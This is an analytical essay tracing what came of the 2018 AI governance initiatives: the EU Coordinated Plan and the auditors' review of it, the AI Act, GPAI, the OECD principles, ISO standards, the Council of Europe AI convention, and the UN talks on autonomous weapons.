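The G7 Research Group scores promises about a year after the summit where they were made. That is too soon to judge the European declaration of April 2018, which set no deadlines. To find out what came of the declaration, a reader has to trace it through the documents that built on it, pick out promises precise enough to check, and see whether anyone has checked them.

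### From a declaration to a plan

The European Commission published *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, a policy paper without legal force, on 25 April 2018, 15 days after the signing. The Commission estimated that governments and companies in the EU had spent €4–5 billion on AI research and development in 2017. It wanted them to invest at least €20 billion by the end of 2020, and more than €20 billion a year over the following decade.

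The Commission meant the first target as a total for 2018 to 2020, or about €7 billion a year. Spending at the 2017 rate would have reached €12–15 billion over those three years without any new policy, so meeting the target would take another €5–8 billion. The Commission was to contribute €1.5 billion through Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme, which would raise the programme's average spending on AI from about €275 million a year to €500 million.

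EU leaders endorsed the idea of a joint plan in June, and national officials discussed it with the Commission until November. The European Commission published the Coordinated Plan on 7 December, with four promises that an outsider could check:

- By mid-2019, every member state would have a national AI strategy, or would add AI to another strategy, and would outline its investment and measures.
- From 2018 to 2020, public and private investment in AI would total at least €20 billion.
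- Over the same period, €1.5 billion would come from Horizon 2020.
- Every year, the Commission and the member states would monitor progress and review the plan.

The plan only "encouraged" states to have a strategy, and left each state to decide its form, content and management. It did not divide the €20 billion among them and set no penalty for failure.

The Commission also described national strategies as in line with what the states had intended in the declaration, but none of the declaration's 14 actions was to write a national strategy. A later document may overstate what an earlier one contained, so such links are worth checking in the earlier text.

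### What the auditors examined

In *EU Artificial intelligence ambition* (2024), special report 08/2024, the European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, assessed how well the Commission had carried out the plan and its 2021 successor. The auditors studied coordination and regulation from 2018 to 2023 and research funding from 2014 to 2022. They read the Commission's internal documents and spending data, interviewed its officials, and compared the plans with American and British ones. They surveyed the authorities responsible for AI in all 27 member states, received replies from 20, and interviewed three. They also examined ten completed research projects and visited four.

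This is much better evidence than the press releases and news reports behind most G7 scores, but it has limits. The auditors were judging the Commission, so they learned about national governments mainly from the survey. They left out training in AI skills and did not analyse the text of the AI Act. They also examined whether the Commission had carried out its plans well, not whether the declaration had caused those plans.

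The auditors counted 60 measures in the 2018 plan, 43 for the Commission and 17 for the member states, even though the states have the main responsibility for promoting AI in the EU.

### The deadline for national strategies

By June 2019, ten of the EU's 28 member states had published a strategy: Czechia, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Portugal, Sweden and the United Kingdom, which was still a member. Five of these had published before the plan. According to the plan's own list, they were Finland, France, Germany, Sweden and the United Kingdom, although stricter compilers would not count Finland's interim report.

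The plan can therefore be credited with at most five strategies by the deadline. Even five is a generous count, because the European Commission had already listed four of those states, all but Lithuania, as drafting a strategy or covering AI in a broader one. Nine other states that were drafting a strategy in December missed the deadline.

The auditors' test was stricter in one respect than the plan, which allowed states to add AI to another strategy. Ireland and the Netherlands had done that by December 2018, so they might have claimed to comply. But the plan also asked states to outline their investment, and many seem not to have done so, since only nine of the 20 authorities that answered the survey had set multi-year targets for public spending on AI.

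Bulgaria, Croatia, Greece and Romania still had no strategy by mid-2023. All but Bulgaria were also among the four EU members that did not sign the declaration in April 2018 but signed it later. Perhaps their governments were less interested in AI policy or had fewer officials to work on it, which would explain both delays. If so, signing early reflected a government's existing interest in AI and did not necessarily increase it.

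### The €20 billion target

The European Court of Auditors found that investment had exceeded the target, but that the gap between the EU and the United States had more than doubled. Both findings rest on estimates from the Commission's own research centre. In *AI Watch*, Evas, Sipinen and colleagues (2022) multiplied total spending on each of several items, such as research, software and salaries, by a share meant to represent AI. For computer hardware and software, their higher estimate used 1.31 per cent, the proportion of information technology patents that concerned AI. If a company spent €1 million on software, €13,100 of it would count as AI investment whether or not the software used AI.

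The auditors' figures, in billions of euros, use the higher estimates:

| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU, all AI investment** | 8.2 | 12.5 | 16.0 |
| **EU, items comparable with the US** | 4.8 | 7.8 | 10.7 |
| **United States, same items** | 9.1 | 14.1 | 21.2 |
| **Gap** | 4.3 | 6.3 | 10.5 |

The first row adds up to €36.7 billion, and the lower estimates give about €31 billion, so the EU seems to have passed €20 billion easily. But the Commission had set that target against a baseline of €4–5 billion for research and development alone. Research and development made up only 30 per cent of the EU's total for 2020, or about €4.8 billion, no more than the 2017 baseline. If research and development spending had been that high in all three years, it would have totalled about €14 billion.

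This does not prove that the EU missed the target, because the two estimates used different methods and the baseline year included Britain. But the EU clearly met the target only under a broad definition of investment, and the Commission had never specified how to measure it.

The estimates also changed between reports. Dalla Benetta, Sobolewski and Nepelski (2021), in *AI Watch*, put total investment in 2019 at €7.9–9 billion. A year later, Evas and colleagues put it at €10.6–12.5 billion, partly because they used scientific publications as well as patents to work out AI's share of research. The higher estimate of research and development spending in 2019 rose from about €0.9 billion to €3.9 billion.

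The US invested 1.9 times as much in AI as the EU in 2018 and 2.0 times as much in 2020. The gap in euros grew mainly because investment more than doubled on both sides. The EU nearly kept pace but did not catch up, so it still failed to meet the plan's ambition of making Europe the world's leading region for AI.

The Commission came close to its spending target. The auditors found €1.4 billion of the promised €1.5 billion, including €0.2 billion for recipients outside the EU. They identified AI grants by searching project titles for terms such as "machine learning", so they probably missed some. The Commission had reported €1.1 billion for 2014 to 2017, but the same search found only €0.4 billion for that period.

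For 2021 and 2022, the auditors counted €1.4 billion in signed grants, almost a third below the target of €2 billion. In its published reply to the audit, the European Commission put the figure at more than €3 billion, which would put it above the target. The Commission had counted money offered in calls for proposals and used its own labels for AI projects.

### Smaller promises

The Coordinated Plan also contained narrower promises, which leave less room for argument about definitions. The table compares five of them with what the auditors found.

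| Promise in the 2018 plan | Result |
|---|---|
| **Final ethics guidelines in March 2019** | Published in April 2019 |
| **Report on gaps in safety and liability law by mid-2019** | Published in February 2020 |
| **Support centre for data sharing by mid-2019** | Only an inactive blog at the time of the audit |
| **€100 million for young AI and blockchain companies in 2020** | Scheme launched in 2020; about half the money went to companies outside the EU |
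| **About €1.5 billion for test sites after 2020** | €110.8 million committed to four sites, launched in 2023 |

The Commission was better at publishing documents than at carrying out projects. The delay to the test sites was partly beyond its control, because the EU was late in adopting the programme that funded them. The company scheme started on time but did not always reach its intended recipients. In a random sample of 20 companies, the auditors found substantial evidence of work on AI or blockchain at only six.

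### Coordination and monitoring

The plan relied on what the EU calls the open method of coordination, in which governments agree on goals and compare their progress without a legal duty to reach them. This can work only if somebody makes the comparison, and the European Court of Auditors found that neither the Commission nor the group of national experts had carried out the yearly reviews. The Commission wrote one internal report on the 2021 plan, in 2022. It was incomplete and left out what the states had done, but it did show that 20 of the 38 actions due by then were late.

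The Commission's Joint Research Centre compared national strategies in three reports between 2020 and 2022, and then stopped. According to a notice on its *AI Watch* page, the dashboard data are no newer than 2020.

The group of national experts was the only body coordinating the plans, and it had no comprehensive mandate or terms of reference. From 2018 to 2022 it hardly discussed research priorities, although research was the largest part of public support for AI. A separate group of experts advised the Commission on digital research, and the two groups did not coordinate. Nobody coordinated AI projects within the EU's own budget either, and the EU paid for three separate classifications of AI.

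The auditors contrasted this with the United States, where a permanent committee had coordinated federal agencies' AI research since 2018. The comparison is a little unfair, because the agencies belong to one government, while the Commission cannot give orders to 27 national governments. EU climate policy is a better comparison. It has a framework for matching national measures to common targets, and the auditors saw nothing in the open method that ruled out a similar framework for AI.

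Without such a framework, the Commission could not say how much any state was contributing to the €20 billion. It also had no evidence that governments were committed to contributing. Researchers did work together across borders. Under Horizon 2020, 42 per cent of AI grants included recipients from at least three member states, compared with 28 per cent of grants across the whole programme. But this money came from the EU budget, so it is not evidence that governments adjusted their own policies. In the press release, the European Court of Auditors said that the Commission's coordination with the states had "limited effects" because the Commission lacked the necessary powers and information.

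### The replies

The European Commission called the 2018 plan a success because 23 member states had adopted strategies, although some did so late. At least four of those strategies were older than the plan. The Commission admitted that the 2018 investment target was out of date. It agreed to set a new one and to monitor the plan regularly with help from the OECD.

The Commission refused to agree on investment targets for each state. It argued that national targets might lead governments to duplicate one another's work in popular areas, such as generative AI, and neglect others. Pooling money makes sense for expensive equipment, since one large supercomputer may be more useful than several small ones. But, as the auditors had found, no single government can miss a common target that has no national shares. The Commission also refused to label AI spending across the whole EU budget or to set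 performance targets specific to AI, mainly because of the extra paperwork.

The member states gave their view in the Council of the European Union's *Council Conclusions on the European Court of Auditors' Special Report No 08/2024* (2024), which economic and finance ministers approved on 5 November. They agreed that the 2018 targets were obsolete, asked for new ones, and called for a revision of the 2021 plan. They shared the Commission's doubts about national targets. They accepted that monitoring needed measurable targets but did not want to burden governments or grant recipients with more reporting. Governments had a stake in these questions, because national targets and closer monitoring would have made it easier to see which of them had done least.

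Some of the promised work on measurement followed. The OECD's *Advancing the Measurement of Investments in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out a method for estimating public and private AI investment in each EU state. By then, at a summit in Paris in February 2025, the EU had announced a new target of mobilising €200 billion. Open Future's *From Frameworks to Factories* (2026), a study of EU funding for AI, reported that the data on both public and private money were still difficult to analyse.

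### What would have happened anyway

Much of the work that followed the declaration had begun before countries signed it, including the policy paper that EU leaders had requested in 2017. The EU had paid for AI research since 2004, and the €1.5 billion came from an existing programme. The Commission had also finished evaluating the EU's laws on product liability and machinery, and the European Parliament had recommended rules on robotics. The forum in which officials discussed the Coordinated Plan grew out of an existing one on digitising industry.

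The declaration's main effect may have been to help produce the plan. The Commission described the plan as building on the declaration, and a public promise by 25 governments probably made it easier to get their ministries to negotiate. But Switzerland agreed to the plan and its annual reviews, as Norway and the EU states did, without having signed the declaration. This is only weak evidence that the declaration mattered little, because it is a single case and the Swiss government may have joined because so many of its neighbours had signed.

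The evidence is stronger that the plan changed national policy. The auditors judged that it was instrumental in triggering national strategies, and a deadline gives a ministry a reason to finish a draft. Lithuania would be the best place to test this, by checking whether its officials began work only after December 2018 and cited the plan.

### From ethics guidelines to the AI Act

In April 2018 the Commission promised ethics guidelines for AI and said it would review existing laws if necessary. It appointed an expert group in June to write the guidelines, and published them in April 2019 after a public consultation. The guidelines did not bind the member states, or even the Commission when it awarded EU money. According to the European Court of Auditors, there was also no mechanism to make sure everyone applied them the same way.

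In June 2019 the expert group recommended a strategy for coordinated enforcement of existing laws on AI across the EU, but the Commission did not adopt one. In February 2020 the Commission published its report on safety and liability and asked the public about further regulation. It proposed the AI Act in 2021, partly based on such consultations. Parliament and the Council agreed on the Act in December 2023, and the EU published the final law in July 2024.

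The Act more plausibly came from the guidelines than from the declaration, because the guidelines were part of a legal review that the Commission continued until it proposed new rules. The EU didn't need either text to have the power to make those rules, because the Commission could already propose laws, and Parliament and the Council could pass them for every member state. A group of countries without such institutions could sign the same declaration, but they would have to negotiate a treaty to get the same result. Parliament and the Council also added a chapter on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, to the Commission's 2021 proposal.

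The European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, sets out how much of the law applies. Bans on certain practices took effect in February 2025, rules for general-purpose models in August 2025, and most other rules in August 2026. A 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate. One reason was that the European standards bodies had missed two deadlines for technical standards meant to help companies comply. By October 2026 they had published only one of these standards.

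Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argued that the Act requires too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment only gave the EU more time. If the new dates hold, the Act will take full effect more than ten years after the declaration.

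## Judging new international bodies by what they produced

The EU could follow its ethics guidelines with a law because it already had institutions that could pass one. Governments that wanted to coordinate more widely had to create a new body or give the work to an existing organisation, and by the end of 2018 they had tried both.

### Signs that a body will work

Leaders can announce an international body long before it has an office. On the day of the announcement, a reader can check three things:

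- **Mandate.** It should contain a task that the body could fail to do, such as publishing a yearly report on AI accidents. "Facilitating collaboration" is too vague.
- **Members.** Governments that have joined count, but governments that the founders hope to recruit don't.
- **Staff and money.** Somebody should have agreed to pay for a secretariat, and for how long. Without one, the body depends on officials who have other jobs.

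The other two tests, the body's first output and what governments did with it, can only be applied later. A statement in which ministers "welcome" a report is weak evidence of use, because they may not have read it. Copied wording is better evidence, because it shows that the drafters worked from the report. The best evidence is a law, budget or official practice that a government changed because of the body's work. Only such a change would show that the body had helped governments to coordinate.

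### The Canada–France panel

President Emmanuel Macron proposed an international panel on AI in March 2018, when he presented France's AI strategy. The model, according to United Nations University's *Why We Need an Intergovernmental Panel for Artificial Intelligence*, was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). IPCC scientists assess published research rather than conducting new research for the panel, so that governments that disagree about policy can argue from the same facts. The article credits the IPCC with laying the foundation for policies that culminated in the Paris Agreement, and considers AI similarly complex and uncertain. But the Paris Agreement came in 2015, 27 years after the IPCC was founded in 1988, and AI would probably change beyond recognition if a panel took that long to help produce a treaty.

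Just before the Charlevoix summit in June 2018, Canada and France called for an "international study group" in the Government of Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence*. The group would include government experts, scientists, and people from industry and civil society, and it "must be able to work independently". It would have a small permanent structure, and a task force would report by the end of the year on how to set up the group. This plan was easier to check than most of the Charlevoix vision because it had a deadline and named the two governments responsible.

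By the deadline, Canada and France had announced a mandate for an International Panel on AI at a G7 conference in Montreal, which ITIF's *G7 Multistakeholder Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) dates to 6 December. The mandate, published by the Prime Minister of Canada, tasked the panel with producing reports and assessments "at the request of its members" and listed eight possible themes, from data privacy to the future of work. But it named no members apart from the two founders and specified no staff, budget or starting date. It also dropped the requirement that the group work independently. Engadget's *Canada and France will explore AI ethics with an international panel* (2018) reported that it was still unclear which other countries would take part, though a French minister expected members from the G7 and the EU.

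The founders were still recruiting the following May. In the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019), the French digital minister, Cédric O, described efforts to "onboard other countries, especially within the G7". By then the plan included a steering committee, a secretariat and an annual conference of experts. According to Global Government Forum's *French and Canadians to launch global panel on ethical AI*, a formal launch was expected at the Biarritz summit in August. That month, *International AI ethics panel must be independent* (2019), published in *Nature*, urged governments to support the panel and protect it from undue influence.

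At Biarritz the leaders instead announced a Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which took another ten months to launch. The French Chamber of Commerce in Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members* describes the steps in between. In October 2019 Macron announced that centres of expertise in Paris and Montreal would support the partnership, with a secretariat at the OECD. G7 ministers agreed in May 2020 to go ahead, and 14 countries and the EU founded GPAI on 15 June. Even then, according to GPAI's *Joint Statement from founding members of the Global Partnership* (2020), the arrangements for the secretariat were still being finalised.

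The purpose had changed along with the name. The study group of June 2018 was meant to analyse scientific, technical and economic information and become a global point of reference. GPAI's experts sat in four working groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation, and the two centres helped them with "practical projects". Some of these projects led to useful reports, such as one in 2021 on how governments could use AI against climate change. But a collection of projects doesn't give governments an agreed account of what AI can do and how dangerous it is.

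The 2018 mandate did not settle who would pay for the staff, and this later put the partnership's future in doubt. The agreement between Canada, France and the OECD on hosting the secretariat ran until December 2023. According to a concept note that GPAI (2024) prepared for its members, talks on a new agreement failed and the members extended the old one by six months. A group of 18 members met five times and proposed either moving the secretariat out of the OECD or merging the partnership with the OECD's own work on AI. GPAI's executive council chose the merger in March 2024. It approved the final text on 26 June and gave ministers until 28 June to object, two days before the extension expired.

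Science|Business reported that Macron and Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, had met privately about GPAI at that month's G7 summit in Italy. The OECD had been running separate secretariats, and its website listed lower costs and less duplication among the reasons for the merger. Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* (2024) found that GPAI had struggled to get a suitable structure, a stable budget and a clear mission. Andrew Wyckoff, who wrote it, expected the merger to solve all three problems, but he used to run the OECD's directorate for science and technology, so he was not a neutral judge of whether the OECD should host GPAI.

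The merged partnership kept the GPAI name. The OECD (2024) announced that the partnership had 44 member countries on six continents, but 38 were OECD members. All 44 take part on an equal footing and decide by consensus. Their representatives must approve any report that carries the GPAI name, so a single government can block one. Experts and the centres, which now include one in Tokyo, can propose projects and join the discussion but cannot vote.

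This is far from a group that "must be able to work independently". Governments also approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, and its reports are still very influential. But the IPCC produces a regular scientific assessment for governments to approve, while GPAI's members decide which subjects it takes up at all.

GPAI passes the tests of having members, staff and output, but there is little evidence that any government changed its policy because of its reports. The UN later took up the idea of a scientific panel, and the General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, almost eight years after Macron's proposal. Readers of the OECD's policy database may not notice how much GPAI has changed, because an entry updated in May 2026 still lists the original four working groups and only two centres.

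### The OECD expert group

The OECD began work at about the same time and finished much sooner. Its committee on digital policy set up an expert group in May 2018 to work out principles for AI. The group had more than 50 members from governments, companies, trade unions, civil society and the technical community. It met in Paris in September and November 2018, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2019, and in Dubai in February. At the end of 2018 it was halfway through its meetings and governments had adopted nothing, so anyone judging it strictly on that date would have said it had no results.

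On 22 May 2019, governments adopted the OECD's Recommendation on AI, which drew on the group's work. It combines principles for everyone who builds or uses AI, such as fairness, transparency, safety and accountability, with recommendations for national policy. The OECD's 36 members at the time and six other countries adhered to it, 42 governments in all. The OECD's *AI policies and initiatives* gives the total as 42 in one passage and forty in another. The same chapter dates the Canadian-French plan to July 2018, a month too late, so its details need checking against the original documents.

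In June 2019, under Japan's presidency, the G20, a group of large economies, adopted AI principles taken from those the OECD had just adopted. In 2018 the G20's digital ministers had only encouraged countries to help people and businesses benefit from AI and other new technologies. China, India and Russia belong to the G20 but not to the OECD, so the principles now had the support of governments that had not adopted the OECD's version. But they were non-binding and general, so a government could endorse them without changing any policy.

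Later uses of the text had more practical consequences. Every member of GPAI had accepted the OECD Recommendation or principles copied from it word for word, and countries that want to join the merged partnership must do the same. When the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, drafted a treaty on AI, it took its definition of an AI system from the OECD. According to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe (2024)), the drafters wanted governments to use the same terms so that their rules would be compatible.

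Sharing a definition is a form of coordination, though a modest one. A definition determines which products a law covers, so a shared one saves companies some of the cost of complying with different rules. The 2018 expert group deserves only part of the credit, because the treaty uses a version that the OECD revised in November 2023.

Governments adopted the OECD group's text a year after the group was created, while Canada and France needed two years just to launch their partnership. The OECD already had staff, a budget and a council of member governments that could adopt the result, all of which Canada and France had to find. The OECD also had the easier job, because writing a set of principles is a single task and running a panel is permanent work. The comparison therefore suggests, but does not prove, that governments get results sooner from an existing organisation.

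If governments rely on existing organisations, several may do the same work. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, still prefer a network of bodies to a single central one, because AI is developing so fast. Wyckoff, one of the four co-authors, can consistently support the merger as well, because two bodies with nearly the same task and secretariats in the same building could merge while standards committees, treaty bodies and summits stayed separate.

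### The standards committee

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish technical standards on subjects from screw threads to data security. Their joint committee on information technology, formed in 1987, created a subcommittee on AI, SC 42, in October 2017. SC 42 first met in Beijing in April 2018. The American National Standards Institute provides its secretariat, and American and Chinese delegates have taken part from the start.

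The delegates represent national standards bodies, not governments. China's body is a government agency, but the American one is a private non-profit organisation. So if both countries vote for the same standard, their governments haven't necessarily agreed on anything. ISO and IEC standards are also voluntary, so neither government has to give anything up.

SC 42 easily passed the early tests. It had members, a secretariat and a clear mandate, which included a common vocabulary for AI and ways of evaluating risks. But it had published no standard on AI itself by the end of 2018. Its vocabulary standard appeared in 2022. In 2023 it published a standard on managing the risks of AI and another, ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organisation should manage its AI systems. Companies can pay an auditor to certify that they meet ISO/IEC 42001.

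Standards can influence governments without a treaty. Under World Trade Organization rules, governments are supposed to base technical regulations on international standards if suitable ones exist. Two governments that follow the same standard will end up with similar rules even if they never negotiate. European standards bodies, for example, have adopted the SC 42 vocabulary. But a shared vocabulary does little to slow a race between rivals, and both sides can agree to it for purely commercial reasons.

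### The UN panel on digital cooperation

In July 2018 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, appointed a High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, chaired by Melinda Gates, the American philanthropist, and Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese company Alibaba. The members served as individuals, so they could not commit any government, and AI was only one of their subjects. But the panel had a definite task and a small secretariat. It delivered its report, *The Age of Digital Interdependence*, in June 2019 and then dissolved as planned.

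The report called for AI systems whose decisions people can explain, and opposed letting machines decide matters of life and death. Guterres responded in 2020 with a "roadmap" for digital cooperation. In September 2024 UN members adopted a Global Digital Compact, in which they agreed to set up the scientific panel that the General Assembly appointed in 2026.

The 2018 panel probably deserves little credit for this result. Guterres appointed a separate advisory body on AI in 2023, and that body proposed the scientific panel. The 2018 panel may have helped to put digital policy on the UN's agenda, but the compact came six years after that panel's appointment and followed several other texts.

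### The judicial charter and the AI convention

Among these efforts, only the Council of Europe's had produced a finished text on AI by the end of 2018. That December its commission on the efficiency of justice, known as CEPEJ, adopted an ethical charter on AI in courts. The charter has five principles:

1. Respect for fundamental rights.
2. Non-discrimination.
3. Quality and security.
4. Transparency, impartiality and fairness.
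5. Control by the user, such as a judge who can depart from a program's suggestion.

According to *The CEPEJ European Ethical Charter on the use of artificial intelligence* (2018), a Council of Europe note that accompanied the charter, the intended readers included public authorities and start-ups that sell legal software, but the charter was not binding on any of them. CEPEJ continued the work by studying whether to certify AI products for courts. In December 2019 it set up a working group on AI and digital justice, which met twice in 2020.

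The Council of Europe also has a binding treaty on AI, a framework convention meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, ordered a study of a possible legal framework on 11 September 2019, nine months after the charter. The study led to negotiations, and the committee adopted the convention on 17 May 2024. The sequence alone does not show that the charter, which was soft law, led to the treaty. Eleven countries from outside Europe took part in the talks, including the United States, Canada and Japan, as did 68 representatives of companies and civil society.

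Some evidence connects the charter to the treaty. The Council of Europe's *Feasibility Study* (2020) describes the charter and its five principles, so the people planning the treaty knew about it. A later Council progress note shows that CEPEJ's working group had instructions to coordinate with the committee preparing the legal framework.

The evidence against a strong connection is better. The feasibility study gives the judicial charter one paragraph in a long survey that also covers data protection, cybercrime, elections, sexism and education. The explanatory report leaves the charter out of its list of AI texts that the negotiators took into account. That list begins with a Council of Europe declaration of February 2019 and includes the OECD principles, UNESCO's recommendation on ethics and the EU's AI Act. The Council of Europe was also interested in AI before the charter, since its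 Parliamentary Assembly had adopted a recommendation on AI and human rights in April 2017.

Similar principles in the charter and the convention would be weak evidence that the charter influenced the convention, because almost every text on AI ethics mentions transparency and discrimination. Minutes in which negotiators cited the charter, or a distinctive phrase that appears in both texts, would be stronger evidence. The charter came first and, on present evidence, probably contributed a little to the convention, though the same long-standing concern with human rights can explain both texts.

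The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe is more likely to have influenced the treaty's form. When it welcomed the finished draft, it recalled that in 2020 it had called for a legally binding instrument, possibly a convention open to countries outside Europe. That call came too late to have prompted the study the governments ordered in 2019, but before they decided to negotiate a binding treaty.

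The convention creates legal duties but leaves governments a lot of freedom in how to meet them. Each party must "adopt or maintain" suitable measures, so existing laws may be enough. The rules apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, a government may either apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures", which can be voluntary. Norway has chosen to apply the principles and Ukraine has chosen other measures, while the EU will rely mainly on its AI Act. The convention does not cover national defence, and governments need not apply it to AI activities that protect their national security.

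No country is legally bound by the Council of Europe's AI convention yet. A government that signs a treaty shows that it intends to join, but it usually takes on the full duties only when it ratifies the text and the treaty enters into force. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. Of the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU, 15 had signed.

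According to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024), the convention needs five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe members, and then a waiting period of at least three months. The EU is not a member, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. At least four more governments have to ratify, including three members. If all four did so in December 2026, the convention would take effect in April 2027.

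A tracker can easily get this wrong, so an official list of ratifications is a safer source. In an August 2025 update to the same article, Werner announced that the treaty had enough ratifications to enter into force that November, including those of Britain, France and Norway. But the treaty database shows that Britain and Norway have only signed, and it does not list France separately.

### The five efforts in 2018 and 2026

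| Body | What existed on 31 December 2018 | What it had produced by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Canada–France panel** | A mandate and two founding governments; no staff, budget or starting date | The Global Partnership on AI, launched in June 2020; expert reports; a merger with the OECD's AI work in July 2024 |
| **OECD expert group** | More than 50 experts and two meetings out of four; no adopted text | The basis for the OECD Recommendation of May 2019, from which the G20 took its principles in June 2019 |
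| **SC 42** | A working committee with a secretariat; no standard on AI itself | Standards on vocabulary (2022), risk management (2023) and the management of AI systems (2023) |
| **UN panel on digital cooperation** | Chairs, members and a secretariat; no report | One report, in June 2019; a distant link to the UN's scientific panel of 2026 |
| **Council of Europe** | A non-binding charter on AI in courts; no treaty negotiations | A convention with 21 signatories and one ratification, not in force in late October 2026 |

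## Judging the UN talks on autonomous weapons

The governments that discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2018 met under an existing treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) of 1980. The treaty allowed its parties, which included the United States, Russia and China, to add binding rules on a particular weapon. No other joint effort of 2018 brought these three governments together with the power to write binding rules. The talks are therefore the best test of how much coordination the main military powers would accept.

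### The convention and its expert group

The CCW contains general provisions, and its five protocols set the rules for particular kinds of weapon. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts meets to discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva* gives the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers as an example of a ban that came before anyone had acquired or used the weapon. Campaigners wanted a similar protocol on autonomous weapons.

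In 2013 the parties agreed to hold an informal meeting on "questions related to emerging technologies" in autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. After three such meetings, they set up the Group of Governmental Experts in December 2016. The group is open to any interested state, UN agencies, the Red Cross and registered campaign groups, not just a small panel of specialists as its name suggests. In April 2018, 84 countries took part. Surber (2018), in *Summary report on the 2nd Session of the Group of Governmental Experts*, counted more than 82 countries at the August session and called for "dialogue instead of monologues".

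The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) opens with the group's mandate for that year. The group had ten days of meetings, and then had to adopt a report by consensus and send it to the parties' annual meeting in November. The mandate did not mention negotiating, so even if every delegation had wanted a ban, the group could only have recommended that the parties start work on one.

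Under the consensus rule, a single objection is enough to stop a decision. A government that dislikes a proposed protocol can therefore prevent other states from writing it, even though the protocol would bind only the states that accept it.

Every participating party had to accept the official report's conclusions and recommendations, so these show what the most reluctant government was willing to accept. The long annex is the chair's own summary of the debate. It covers many more ideas but attributes most of them to "some delegations", so readers usually have to look elsewhere to find out which states held a view.

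### The proposals of 2018

The report sorts the proposals into four categories, which it describes as not necessarily mutually exclusive. The names in the last column come partly from Wareham's (2018) *Report on Activities*, an account of the April session by the coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

| Option | What states would agree | Positions in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| **Binding treaty** | Prohibitions and regulations, or a duty to keep human control | Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiations; the Non-Aligned Movement and the African Group also favoured a treaty |
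| **Political declaration** | Non-binding principles on human control and accountability, with reviews of new technology | France and Germany had proposed it in 2017 |
| **Practical measures** | Shared methods for checking that new weapons are legal | Argentina and Australia submitted papers on such reviews |
| **No new legal measures** | Nothing beyond existing law | France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States rejected negotiations on new law |

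France appears twice because a government could oppose a treaty and still support a declaration. Some delegations regarded a declaration as an interim step towards a treaty because they thought non-binding measures might be inadequate for these weapons. About two dozen states, most of them European, saw no need for new law yet, which was a softer position than that of the five in the last row.

The practical dispute was over the group's mandate for 2019. Austria, Brazil and Chile wanted it to "negotiate a legally-binding instrument to ensure meaningful human control over critical functions", meaning the selection and attack of targets. Germany suggested a smaller change that would have focused the group on "exploring and agreeing options for an Outcome Document". At its August session, the group recommended neither and asked for another ten days of meetings on almost the same terms as in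 2018.

At the annual meeting in November, Russia, Israel, South Korea and the United States indicated they would not support treaty negotiations, according to Amnesty International's *Public opposition to killer robots grows*. The parties agreed to continue the talks, but Human Rights Watch (2019) complained that they had set no clear objective or timetable for a treaty.

### The ten possible guiding principles

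The group's main achievement in August was a list of ten "possible guiding principles". In shortened form, they are:

1. International humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, applies fully to autonomous weapons.
2. Humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine.
3. States must ensure accountability, including through a responsible chain of human command and control.
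4. States must determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon.
5. Those who develop or buy such weapons should consider hacking, proliferation and the risk that terrorists acquire them.
6. Risk assessment should be part of design, testing and deployment.
7. States should consider how the technology could help them comply with the law.
8. Policymakers should not treat the technology as if it were human.
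9. Policy should not hamper peaceful uses of autonomous technology.
10. The CCW is an appropriate forum for the issue.

States affirmed these "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", so they could abandon any of them later. The first, third and fourth mostly restate existing law. The last three are about how to conduct the debate. None sets a deadline or provides for anyone to check compliance.

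The principles also do not define autonomous weapons, prohibit them, or require that a person approve an attack or be able to stop it. Delegations generally regarded human control as a core concept in the debate, though some saw difficulties with it. The agreed text relies on responsibility instead, and its one mention of human "command and control" refers to the military hierarchy, not to any particular attack.

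One weapon that delegations described in 2018 shows why the difference matters. Soldiers choose an area and fire an artillery warhead containing two anti-tank munitions into it. Each munition can scan a circle 200 metres across with heat and radar sensors. It attacks if it detects a target and otherwise destroys itself. Nobody can intervene after the munitions are released. The system had been in service for fifteen years and had passed legal reviews in two countries.

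This weapon seems compatible with all ten principles, since the commander who orders the shot remains responsible for it. It would be legal under a treaty requiring "meaningful human control" only if choosing the area counted as enough control. The states that accepted the principles had therefore not answered the main question a treaty would have to settle.

The parties endorsed the principles in 2019 and added an eleventh, on interaction between humans and machines. They remained soft law.

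### The arguments over a treaty

Supporters of a treaty argued that existing law applied to autonomous weapons but was not enough. That law requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians and avoid disproportionate harm. Some delegations doubted that anyone could simply program a machine to comply, and thought there might be gaps in accountability when it failed. They also raised dangers that the laws of war do little to address, such as an arms race, the spread of these weapons to terrorists, and a greater willingness to use force.

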